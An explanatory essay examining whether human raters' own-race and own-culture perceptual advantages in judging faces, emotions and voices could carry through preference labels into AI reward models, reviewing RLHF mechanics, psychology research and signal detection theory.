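# Whether human raters' perceptual in-group biases propagate into reward models

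## How human judgments become a reward signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use one when they cannot write down what makes an output good. They ask raters (also called annotators or labellers) to compare outputs. They then fit the reward model to the raters' answers and train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The scores therefore depend on what the raters can perceive. People often recognise faces, and sometimes read emotions and voices, more accurately when the other person belongs to their own group. If this difference in accuracy affects raters' comparisons, a reward model might learn it.

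Suppose a rater must choose which of two AI-generated portraits looks more like a woman in a photograph. One portrait is accurate, but the other gets her jaw and the set of her eyes wrong, which a friend of hers would notice at once. The rater, who belongs to a different ethnic group from the woman, thinks both look equally like her. The form has no "cannot tell" option, so the rater picks the portrait with the nicer light, which happens to be the worse likeness, and that choice goes into the training data.

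The scene is invented, but the task is routine in research on image and video generation. For *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on face swapping, 42 raters from a platform's labelling workforce compared two candidate swaps with photos of the target person. They judged realism and likeness ("How well the generated face preserves the identity of the target person"), and gave 2,983 labels for likeness. *MYSTIQUE* used those labels only to evaluate its method. *AnyID* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to train a system that generates videos of a given person from reference photos and clips. Annotators compared two generated videos with a full set of clips of the real person, then picked the one that better preserved the person's identity and the one that better followed the text prompt. A pair counted only if one video clearly won on both. This rule discards pairs where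 annotators saw no difference, but keeps pairs where they were confident and wrong. If annotators see fewer differences between faces from a group other than their own, fewer pairs showing that group will reach the training set.

The same paper has a little evidence of what people do when a rating criterion is hard to apply. In a separate study, 20 participants voted on criteria that included whether elements such as hairstyle and clothing had stayed the same. Interviews afterwards showed that many had let the naturalness of the video influence that vote. This is the same substitution the imagined rater made with the light, though the study did not concern groups.

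Some researchers avoid using strangers' judgments of likeness. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark with ten consenting subjects, accepted only raters who knew the person in the picture or were that person. Such raters can draw on their memory of the face, while hired raters usually have only the reference image.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, uses human choices to train a model. In the process described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, give it a prompt, and sample two or more outputs. A rater chooses between the outputs, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Raters can often also say how strongly they prefer one output. An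 early eight-point scale ran from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint, so raters could not record a tie. Before training, though, developers commonly keep only which output the rater preferred, so a hesitant guess about two portraits counts as much as a confident choice.

Next comes the reward model itself. Developers usually take a pretrained language model (the base model), remove its final output layer and attach a small component that returns a single number, the score of an output given its prompt. They fit these scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

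$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the reward margin, the difference between the two scores. Raters should choose A half the time at a margin of 0, about 73% of the time at a margin of 1, and about 88% at a margin of 2. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons show how outputs rank against each other but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

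Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is $-\log \sigma(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected}))$. It is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if the model scores it 2 points below. The calculation doesn't include which portrait was actually the better likeness, so if the rater chose the worse one, the penalty pushes the model toward favoring it.

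The formula also has no term for the annotator. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, point out that the formula treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and ignoring this can bias the estimated rewards. A common fix multiplies the margin by a reliability parameter $\beta$ for each annotator, which is larger for people whose choices follow the underlying reward more closely. But a single $\beta$ assumes that a person is equally reliable on everything. Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others, and they describe newer models that let $\beta$ vary with the type. A rater who judges faces from one group well and faces from another badly is an example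 of this variation, which the standard formula cannot represent.

In the last step the reward model takes over from the raters. The model in training, or policy, produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

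where $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ is an output it produces, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that training started from. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need it because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from and still mislead, since optimisation seeks out the outputs whose scores are too high. Errors in the reward model can matter without any further training, too. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several outputs and returns the one with the highest score.

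Image and video researchers have built reward models specifically for likeness. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, describes Identity-GRPO, whose developers trained a reward model on human feedback to score whether a character remains the same person across the frames of a video. Training against this reward model improved identity consistency by 18.9%. Identity-GRPO is the closest real counterpart to the imagined portraits. Wang and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model, so mistaken labels would affect the policy directly.

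It is less clear how much errors about likeness would matter there. Wang and colleagues compared their system with a version that skipped the preference stage. The 1,000 preference pairs raised the similarity between generated and real faces, measured by a face-recognition network, only from 72.61% to 73.22%. A score for how well the person's appearance followed the prompt rose much more, from 80.77% to 86.56%. Human labels did little for measured likeness in that system, so errors about likeness could do only limited harm.

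### How much of the judging people still do

Human judgment enters again once a system is running. An oversight judgment is a human decision to accept, reject or flag an AI system's output or action, such as when a moderator clears a generated picture for publication or an engineer stops an AI agent from deleting a file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to use oversight both to improve a model during training and, through monitoring, to limit harm if training has failed. It lists auditing generated content by hand as one way to catch misuse. Supervision gets harder as a system's abilities outgrow those of its overseer, so for sufficiently powerful systems Google DeepMind plans to use AI for part of the oversight.

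Training has already moved some way in that direction, though nobody outside the leading companies can say how far. Lambert, in a September 2026 version of the textbook, describes the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the program supplies the reward without relying on a rater's perception. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits this method with substantial gains in both fields. The paper says it remains unclear how to scale up expert human supervision for "fuzzy" tasks, such as diplomacy or moral philosophy, which are hard to check easily and objectively. Its own experiments on such tasks use a strong language model in place of the human expert. Liu and colleagues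 regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

Likeness is partly objective and partly a matter of judgment. Face-recognition software can score it, and Wang and colleagues evaluated their system this way. For training, however, they used annotators because, they argued, a pixel-by-pixel error measure matches human perception poorly.

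AI judges, language models that compare outputs in a rater's place, have reduced the remaining human share mainly because they are cheaper. By Lambert's estimate for 2026, a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Models now write most of the example answers that developers use for instruction training. Preference labels are a more mixed case, since academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some researchers send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. If telling apart two faces or two tones of voice counts as difficult, people would still judge the cases where their perception matters. Using an AI judge for those cases would not necessarily avoid raters' biases, since the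 judge may itself have learned from human labels.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If raters perceived some groups less accurately than others, it would be doubtful that human labels have low bias. Random errors are noise, which more data can average out, but errors that cluster on faces from particular groups are a bias, even if each one is unintentional.

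### The argument and its four premises

A person has an own-group advantage when they perceive or judge members of their own group more accurately than members of another. In face recognition, researchers usually call this the own-race bias, the cross-race effect or the other-race effect. The advantage concerns only accuracy, so a rater can have it without in-group favouritism, the tendency to treat or rate one's own group better.

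The argument that this advantage reaches reward models has four premises:

1. People perceive members of their own group more accurately than members of other groups.
2. Rating tasks draw on that perception.
3. The resulting errors survive when developers pool labels from many raters.
4. The reward model learns the errors from the labels, and does not merely inherit a similar weakness from the pretraining of its base model.

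The conclusion is that the reward model scores content about some groups less accurately, or less favourably, than content about others.

The first premise comes from psychology and has been studied the longest. The second is true for some tasks and clearly false for others. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked about the South African president, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, which took knowledge of politics and perhaps a preference for caution, but no skill in perceiving South Africans. Raters do need perceptual skill to judge a likeness, the emotion in a synthetic voice, or the tone of a message in an unfamiliar dialect.

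Whether errors survive pooling depends heavily on who the raters are. If they come from many groups, those who perceive a given face accurately can outvote the others or at least dilute their errors. If most come from one group, most will find the same faces hard, and adding more raters from that group will not help much. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and lists as open questions in the field who these workers are, whether they are diverse, and how few of them can suitably represent a population.

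The fourth premise is the easiest to assume without evidence. A base model may already have learned more about some groups than others from its pretraining data, so a reward model's poor ranking of portraits of one group does not show that raters caused the problem. A convincing test would train reward models from the same base model on labels that different groups of raters gave to the same outputs, then check whether the weakness differs depending on which group supplied the labels.

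The "less accurately" part of the conclusion follows fairly directly, because if raters cannot tell the good likeness from the poor one, the reward model has little to learn the difference from. The "less favourably" part needs more support. In the opening case both portraits show the same woman, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the rater's mistake gives no reason for all portraits of her group to score lower than portraits of another. Raters would have to compare outputs that differ in the group they depict, or in the dialect they use, and misjudge one side more often than the other.

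No published study appears to have traced an own-group advantage through all four steps, from the rater's perception to the reward model's score. The evidence comes from separate studies in psychology, data annotation and machine learning, most of which test only one step.

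## Own-group advantages in perceiving faces, emotions and voices

The first premise requires that people perceive members of their own group more accurately than members of other groups. Psychologists usually find this advantage with faces, where they have tested it most thoroughly, though it is more reliable among White participants than among others. Studies of facial emotion have conflicting results. The advantage can be large for voices, at least when the speaker uses a language that isn't the listener's own.

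### Remembering and matching faces

Research on the own-race bias developed around court cases. In 1971 five White eyewitnesses wrongly identified five Black men in a Florida robbery and murder, and defence investigators later found the three men responsible. At one of the trials, the court refused to let a psychologist testify about errors in recognising people of another race, partly because hardly any research existed. John Brigham, who had helped the psychologist look for research, later co-wrote what became a standard review of the subject. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 39 research articles with nearly 5,000 participants.

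Most of these eyewitness studies test memory. In the usual recognition task, participants look at faces, typically for about three seconds each. A few minutes later they see the same faces mixed with new ones and say whether each is old or new. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm. Every participant does this for faces of their own race and of another. A minority of studies instead use a line-up, in which the participant studies one face and then tries to pick it out from six to eight similar ones.

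Participants had more hits (correctly recognising a face they had seen) with own-race faces, an effect size of 0.24, and fewer false alarms (wrongly recognising a new face), an effect size of 0.39. An effect size here is the difference between the two scores divided by their standard deviation. Meissner and Brigham estimated that people were 1.4 times more likely to recognise a face they had seen if it was of their own race, and about 1.6 times more likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race. Measures of sensitivity such as d′ combine hits and false alarms to show how well someone tells old faces from new, however readily they answer "old". The effect on those measures was 0.82, and it was much larger in studies from the 1970s (1.35) than in those from the 1990s (0.64).

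Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, a critical review by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, reports that Lee and Penrod's 2022 meta-analysis of 24,937 participants found an effect of comparable size. *How is race perceived during adolescence?*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies of people aged about 10 to 22, found an effect size of only 0.24.

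*On the Other Side of the Fence* (Kloth, Shields and Rhodes, 2014) reports a d′ of 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces among 40 Asian and 40 European students in Australia. With these scores, a person who leans towards neither answer would be correct about 63% of the time for own-race faces and 60% for other-race faces. The task was hard, since participants saw eight faces at once for 16 seconds, and the effect was weaker than the average in the meta-analyses.

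The own-race advantage also differs a good deal between groups of participants. In Meissner and Brigham's data, the effect on sensitivity was 1.06 for White participants and 0.66 for Black participants, mainly because other-race faces raised the false alarms of White participants much more. Töredi and colleagues report that Lee and Penrod found a complete crossover, in which each group does best with its own faces, in fewer than half of the studies they examined. A 2023 meta-analysis by Katzman and Kovera, limited to Black and White people, found an own-race advantage for White participants but not for Black participants.

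Töredi and colleagues suspect that minority status is part of the reason. Members of a minority see majority faces constantly, and they may have more to lose by confusing them. About 52% of studies in which Black minority participants viewed White faces found a significant own-race bias, as did about 59% of those with Asian minority participants. Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between studies, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The one direct test that Töredi and colleagues know of, three experiments by Vingilis-Jaremko and colleagues (2020), found an own-race bias in every group. Still, the evidence that White raters in a mostly White country have trouble with Black or Asian faces is stronger than the evidence that Black or Asian raters there have trouble with White faces.

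Race may be too coarse a category. Chiroro and colleagues (2008), whose study Töredi and colleagues describe, tested Black and White South Africans on faces from South Africa and the United States. Each group had an advantage with faces of its own race only when those faces were South African. A White South African rater might therefore have no advantage with White American faces.

Rhodes and Anastasi (2012), in *The Own-Age Bias in Face Recognition*, found that age matters too, with effects of 0.23 for both hits and false alarms when people judged faces of their own age group rather than another. The hit effect is about the same as for race, and the false-alarm effect is smaller. Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults' recognition*, note that psychologists have reported similar biases for sex and sexual orientation.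 They don't give effect sizes, so it would be premature to treat an own-gender effect as comparable.

A rater who compares a generated portrait with a photograph sees both on the screen and hardly needs memory. A closer laboratory task is matching, in which participants see two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, gave this task to 70 Asian and 70 White participants in Britain. The table shows the share of correct answers.

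| Faces | What the pair showed | Asian participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Same person | 68% | 58% |
| Asian | Different people | 75% | 63% |
| White | Same person | 69% | 74% |
| White | Different people | 75% | 79% |

Each group did better than the other with faces of its own race, but Asian participants' advantage with Asian faces was larger (an effect size of 1.36 for the difference in d′ between groups) than White participants' advantage with White faces (0.52). Asian participants who had spent longer in Britain showed a smaller gap between Asian and White faces, which may account for some of the imbalance. White participants also did better than Asian participants with Black faces, which were other-race faces for both groups.

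The same people then sorted photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. Putting different people in the same pile counted as an error. White participants averaged 1.9 errors with Asian faces and 0.9 with White faces, while Asian participants averaged 1.4 with White faces and 1.0 with Asian faces. The own-race bias therefore doesn't depend on remembering a face, and someone rating likenesses could have it.

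### Emotions in faces

The standard source on emotions, Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that people read expressions such as a smile or a scowl better when they belong to someone from their own culture. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) cites the meta-analysis's average in-group advantage as 9%.

In a commentary on that meta-analysis, the psychologist David Matsumoto objected that some study designs can appear to show an in-group advantage when none exists. If Chinese participants recognise emotions better in Chinese faces than in Dutch ones, they may be better at reading their own group, or the Chinese people in the pictures may have made clearer expressions. If Dutch participants beat Chinese participants on Dutch faces, they may be better at the task whoever is in the picture. To separate these possibilities,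 researchers need a balanced design, in which both groups judge faces from both groups.

Cong and colleagues ran such a study with 1,500 people, about half Chinese and half Dutch. They used short silent videos of Chinese and Dutch people expressing eight emotions, including anger, pride and compassion. The same people appeared in spontaneous clips, retelling an event from their own lives, and in posed clips, showing the emotion on request. Each participant watched 64 clips from both cultures and chose one of the eight emotions for each.

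The researchers had predicted that each group would do better with its own culture's expressions, but the results did not support this. Dutch participants were about 5 percentage points more accurate than Chinese participants on posed Dutch expressions, but they were also about 2 points more accurate on posed Chinese expressions. Both groups found the posed Chinese expressions easier than the Dutch ones. The differences were smaller for spontaneous expressions, and the two groups did about equally well on the Chinese clips. If the researchers had tested only Chinese participants, or shown only Dutch faces, they would have reported an in-group advantage. The prediction failed even though they had dropped every clip that people from the performer's own culture could not recognise above chance, which should have favoured the in-group.

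The posed clips do show an own-group advantage in a weaker sense. The Dutch participants' lead was about 3 points larger on Dutch expressions than on Chinese ones, and this interaction was statistically significant. A small benefit of shared culture therefore remains after accounting for the Dutch participants' better overall performance and the clearer Chinese expressions. The Dutch participants were still more accurate on the posed Chinese clips, so they would have been the better choice for labelling those clips. For spontaneous expressions, the interaction was smaller and fell just short of significance.

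Other balanced studies have had mixed results. Cong and colleagues describe one by Fang and Ge (2024), in which Canadian and Chinese participants each had an in-group advantage for both posed and spontaneous expressions, though it covered only anger and disgust. Reyes and colleagues tested whether race matters when culture is the same. They recruited 40 South Asian and 40 White participants, all born and raised in Canada, and photographed other Canadians from the same two groups posing six emotions and a neutral face. They scored participants by hit rate, corrected for overusing an answer, since someone who calls every face angry will get all the angry ones right. South Asian faces were slightly easier for everyone (0.48 against 0.45), and White participants did slightly better overall (also 0.48 against 0.45). Neither group had an advantage with faces of its own race.

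These results fit the idea that cultures have "dialects" of expression, small differences in how people move their faces when they are angry or pleased. In a study of people from Canada and Gabon by Elfenbein and colleagues (2007), the in-group advantage was larger for emotions that the two groups expressed with more different muscle movements. It disappeared when the pictures showed both groups making identical movements. If this idea is right, raters have trouble with expressions that differ from those they grew up with, and a difference in skin colour alone shouldn't matter much. The size of the effect would then vary between pairs of cultures, which may be one reason the literature is so inconsistent.

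### Emotions in voices

The in-group advantage looks stronger in speech. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, tested 24 Canadian and 23 Chinese listeners in Montreal. Native speakers of English, Mandarin and Hindi had recorded nonsense sentences, such as "I nestered the flugs", in angry, fearful, happy and sad tones. The words gave no clue to the emotion, so listeners had to rely on the sound. Neither group spoke Hindi. These are their average scores, again corrected for overused answers.

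| Listeners | English | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In this study, each group outscored the other in its own language, and the gaps were several times larger than those in the Chinese–Dutch face study. They were largest for happiness. For low-intensity happiness in Mandarin, Canadian listeners scored 0.23 and Chinese listeners 0.69. Both groups scored higher for high-intensity sadness, with Canadians at 0.67 and Chinese listeners at 0.84. Most of the Chinese participants spoke some English and had lived in Montreal for about a year on average, but they still scored lower than the Canadians in English.

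Two features of the study probably make the effect look bigger than it would be in ordinary speech. Zhang and Pell chose the recordings that native listeners had recognised best, which favours native listeners in both languages. They also used nonsense sentences, which removed the verbal meaning that a rater who understands the language could otherwise use. The low Hindi scores are harder to interpret, because native Hindi listeners had also found the Hindi recordings less clear than English and Mandarin speakers found the recordings in their own languages.

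People seem to recognise emotions better in the laughs, cheers and sighs of their own culture, even though these sounds contain no language. In *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013), 30 Dutch students listened to such sounds from Dutch, British and Namibian people and chose whether each expressed triumph, relief, amusement or sensual pleasure. They recognised the Dutch sounds better than the Namibian ones but no better than the British ones. Since all the listeners were Dutch, the Namibian sounds might have been harder for anybody to recognise, which is the weakness Matsumoto complained of.

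Neither study varied accent within a single language, though someone rating synthetic English speech is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar accent than a foreign language. If familiarity with a culture's way of speaking drives the effect, an unfamiliar accent should cause less difficulty than a foreign language, and a closely related accent might cause none. Sauter's result for British sounds suggests this, but the sounds contained no words, and scores were close to the maximum, which would hide small differences.

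### Experience or categorisation

Most explanations of the own-race bias start from one of two ideas, the first of which is perceptual experience. People learn which details distinguish the faces around them, and those details may be less useful for other faces. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency* (Voss, Corser and colleagues, 2025) cites early research which found that White participants tended to describe faces by eye colour, hair colour and hair texture, while Black participants mentioned eye size, eyebrows, ears and chins. Eye colour is much more useful for telling White people apart than for telling Black people apart.

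Psychologists often picture this as a "face space", in which each face is a point and similar faces lie close together. The dimensions of the space come from the faces a person has met, so faces of another race bunch together and become easy to confuse. Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, found signs of this bunching in electrical brain activity recorded from the scalps of East Asian and White participants. They could tell from the recordings which face a participant was looking at, but less accurately when the face was of another race.

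The other idea, social categorisation, is that people are able to tell other-race faces apart but make less effort to do so. On this view, they notice the person's race first, treat them as a member of an out-group and pay less attention to what makes them an individual. Meissner and Brigham found no correlation between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces across 14 samples. A newer study, *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, found that people with more implicit bias remembered such faces less well, but only if they were good at recognising faces in general.

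The best evidence for experience comes from adoption studies. Studies of Asian adults who had grown up in European families found that the own-race bias was absent or even reversed. In one study described by Voss and colleagues, Korean adoptees recognised White faces better than Asian ones, while other Korean adults showed the opposite. Both groups were Korean, but the adoptees had grown up seeing different faces. However, adoption may also have changed whom they saw as part of their own group, which would fit the categorisation explanation. The South African study is similarly ambiguous. Töredi and colleagues take it as support for a social explanation, but people in South Africa also have far more practice with South African faces.

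The best evidence for categorisation comes from experiments that change which group viewers think a face belongs to without changing the face itself. Bernstein and colleagues told White American students that some White faces belonged to students at their own university and others to students at a rival one. The students remembered the supposed rivals less well, which shows that a label can worsen memory for a face. But if categorisation explains the own-race bias, a label should also be able to improve memory for other-race faces, and it did not when Shriver and colleagues tried this with Black faces.

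Hehman and colleagues then argued that race had been too conspicuous for the university label to matter. They showed Black and White faces in groups of eight, arranged by race or by university. White students had the usual own-race bias when the faces were arranged by race, but arranging them by university eliminated it, and students remembered faces of both races better if they were from their own university. This was the first apparent case of a label raising other-race memory to the level of own-race memory.

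Kloth and colleagues repeated the design with Asian and European faces, and with participants from both groups. Arranging the faces by university made no difference to the own-race bias, and participants remembered faces from their own university no better than the others. Eye tracking showed that they did look more at faces from their own university, so the label affected their attention without improving their memory. One failed replication with different faces doesn't refute the original study, but that study was the strongest evidence for categorisation accounts.

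Wang and colleagues tested whether people process own-race and other-race faces in fundamentally different ways. If they do, skill with one should poorly predict skill with the other. But in a matching task, participants who were good with own-race faces also tended to be good with other-race faces, with correlations in d′ between 0.42 and 0.62. Photo pairs that Asian participants found hard were also hard for White participants, though the agreement was much weaker for Asian faces than for Black or White ones. If participants were trying harder with own-race faces, they should have spent longer on them, but they did not consistently do so.

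That counts against two wholly separate ways of seeing faces. It counts less clearly against a smaller role for motivation, because a person might process all faces the same way but take less care with some. General ability or diligence could also produce the correlations in d′. Wang and colleagues try to rule this out by showing that accuracy on same-person pairs did not correlate with accuracy on different-person pairs, although each correlated across races. But a habit of answering "same" would also produce that pattern, because it raises accuracy on same-person pairs and lowers it on different-person pairs for faces of every race.

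Some results still support a motivational explanation of the other-race effect. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of social motivation on the other-race effect*, found that the bias disappeared when participants thought the other-race faces had high social status. Many psychologists now combine motivation and experience, as in the categorisation–individuation model, which holds that experience helps only if people are motivated to use it.

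The evidence is more one-sided for emotional sounds. In a second experiment, Sauter told Dutch listeners that each block of sounds was either Dutch or foreign, but every block contained equal numbers of Dutch and Namibian sounds. The sounds' actual origin affected how well listeners recognised the emotion, but the origin listeners believed they had did not. In the first experiment, listeners couldn't tell which sounds were Dutch. A rater could therefore misread a foreign speaker's laugh without knowing that the speaker was foreign, and hiding the speaker's origin would not help.

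### Which effects could matter in rating tasks

The own-race bias in judging likeness is the strongest candidate to carry over into reward models, above all when White raters judge Asian faces, where the gap in the matching task was 10 to 12 percentage points. Ordinary rating work could widen the gap, because raters paid by the task have a reason to hurry and a generated portrait is never the same picture as the reference photo. Meissner and Brigham found a larger own-race effect on sensitivity when participants had less time to study each face, and a larger effect on hits when the second photograph was not identical to the first.

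Raters of the same race as the person in the picture would still make many mistakes, since Asian participants got 25% to 32% of the Asian pairs wrong. Knowing the person matters far more than sharing their race. *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, a pair of memory experiments, found that familiarity had at least ten times as large an effect as race, and at least thirty times as large when the photographs differed between learning and test. This supports using raters who knew the person or were that person, as *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* did.

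It would also be difficult to find and exclude the raters with the strongest bias, because the bias is steadier as a group average than in individuals. When Brigham and colleagues tested 129 people twice, two days apart, the size of a person's own-race bias on the first test correlated only 0.21 with its size on the second.

Raters may misjudge more than likeness when they look at other-race faces. Shoura and colleagues reconstructed what participants saw from their brain activity, and other-race faces came out younger, more typical and more expressive than they should have. If raters see faces this way, they might accept a portrait of a 50-year-old when the prompt asked for a 40-year-old. This evidence is indirect, and a study of actual ratings would be needed to show that raters make such errors.

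Facial emotion is a poor basis for arguing that raters' in-group biases propagate into reward models. In the largest balanced test, the benefit of shared culture was about 3 percentage points for posed expressions and smaller for spontaneous ones. One group of raters was also better overall, and a developer who saw only that some raters disagreed about some faces could easily mistake this difference for an own-group advantage.

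Tone of voice is more of a concern, particularly when people rate speech in a second language. A company is unlikely to ask someone who knows no Mandarin to judge a Mandarin voice, but it may well hire fluent non-native speakers to judge English ones. The Chinese listeners in Montreal were roughly in that position, and they scored 0.15 below the Canadians on English. The gap would probably be smaller with real sentences. But such raters could still miss what a native speaker would hear when the words don't make the speaker's feelings clear, as when a synthetic voice has to sound mildly pleased.

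## Perceptual error, favouritism and difference in values

Raters from two groups can label the same outputs differently even if both perceive them equally well. A rater's group can affect a label in at least four ways. The rater may be less sensitive to differences within another group, so that two faces or two tones of voice seem alike. The rater may notice the differences but apply a shifted criterion, for instance by calling unfamiliar speech rude on weaker grounds than familiar speech. In-group favouritism may lead the rater to treat members of their own group more kindly. Or the rater may hold different values, or have had experiences that others haven't, and give a considered answer that another group would not. Only the lower sensitivity is an own-group advantage of the kind psychologists have measured with faces and voices. But any of the four can produce the same label, and several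 can affect one rater at once.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from criterion. Suppose a rater has to flag rude messages. The theory assumes that every message gives the rater some impression of rudeness, which is stronger on average for rude messages than for harmless ones, though the two overlap. The rater flags a message if the impression passes a certain level, the criterion. Flagging a rude message is a hit, and flagging a harmless one is a false alarm. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

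$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average impression a rater forms of a rude message and of a harmless one. A rater with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell rude messages from harmless ones. The criterion measure, $c$, is 0 for a rater who leans neither towards flagging messages nor against it, and negative for one who flags readily.

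Here are three invented raters who each judged 100 rude and 100 harmless messages.

| Rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| C | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

For rater C, $z(0.93)$ is 1.476 and $z(0.31)$ is −0.496, which gives a $d'$ of 1.97 and a $c$ of −0.49. B and C each flagged 31 harmless messages, but for different reasons. B often confuses rude messages with harmless ones. C tells them apart about as well as A does but flags messages on a weaker impression of rudeness. Asking C to be more lenient would help, but asking the same of B would make B miss even more rude messages. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar confusion in medicine, where radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they used different criteria.

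Both patterns occur with faces. In the British photo-matching study, White participants' average scores give a $d'$ of about 1.45 for White faces and 0.53 for Asian faces, with $c$ below 0.1 for both. They were therefore less sensitive to Asian faces but did not lean towards either answer. In the memory test of *Spotting missing or wanted people*, participants were less sensitive to Indian faces than to Caucasian ones and more willing to say that they had seen an Indian face before.

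Preference labels come from comparisons, not flags. A rater asked which of two messages is ruder can pick the one that gives the stronger impression of rudeness, without using a criterion. If impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, the share of correct choices between a rude and a harmless message is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$. This share is 92% for A and C and 76% for B, so C's readiness to flag seems to do no harm in comparisons.

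Whether it really has depends on where the shift in $c$ came from. A change in $c$ can be perceptual, although researchers often attribute changes in $d'$ to perception and changes in $c$ to how people decide to answer. Witt, Taylor and colleagues disproved that assumption in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. They simulated viewers who called lines of 5 and 7 cm short or long, always with a cut-off of 6 cm. The tails changed only the length the viewers perceived, by 13% in either direction, which shifted $c$ and left $d'$ unchanged.

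Rater C might have a similar illusion, hearing every message in an unfamiliar dialect as ruder than it is. Suppose the dialect adds 0.49 standard deviations to C's impression of rudeness. When C compares two equally harmless messages, only one of them in that dialect, C will call that one ruder about 64% of the time. If C instead merely flags doubtful cases to be safe, that habit need not affect a comparison.

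### Three labels and their possible causes

A rater who picks at random between two portraits of a woman from another group has a $d'$ of 0 for that pair. The choice doesn't depend on a criterion, and favouritism gives the rater no reason to choose either portrait, since both show the same woman. Values don't explain the choice either, provided the question is only which portrait looks more like her. Favouritism could still matter if the rater doesn't bother to look closely at faces from other groups. A bonus for correct answers would help to distinguish this carelessness from perceptual error. If the rater then did as well as with faces from their own group, the cause was probably carelessness.

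The second label concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. In AAL, "Don't nobody never say nothing to them" means that nobody ever says anything to them. A rater who doesn't know the construction could take it for an order to shun someone and mark it as offensive. Even professional listeners often misunderstand AAL. Jones and Kalbfeld's *Testifying While Black* describes an experiment in which 27 Philadelphia court reporters heard recordings of AAL sentences, including this one. They transcribed 59.5% of the sentences correctly and paraphrased only 33% correctly. Black reporters did not do significantly better than White ones, and they often explained that they didn't speak that way themselves. The relevant group for this label may therefore be AAL speakers, whatever their race.

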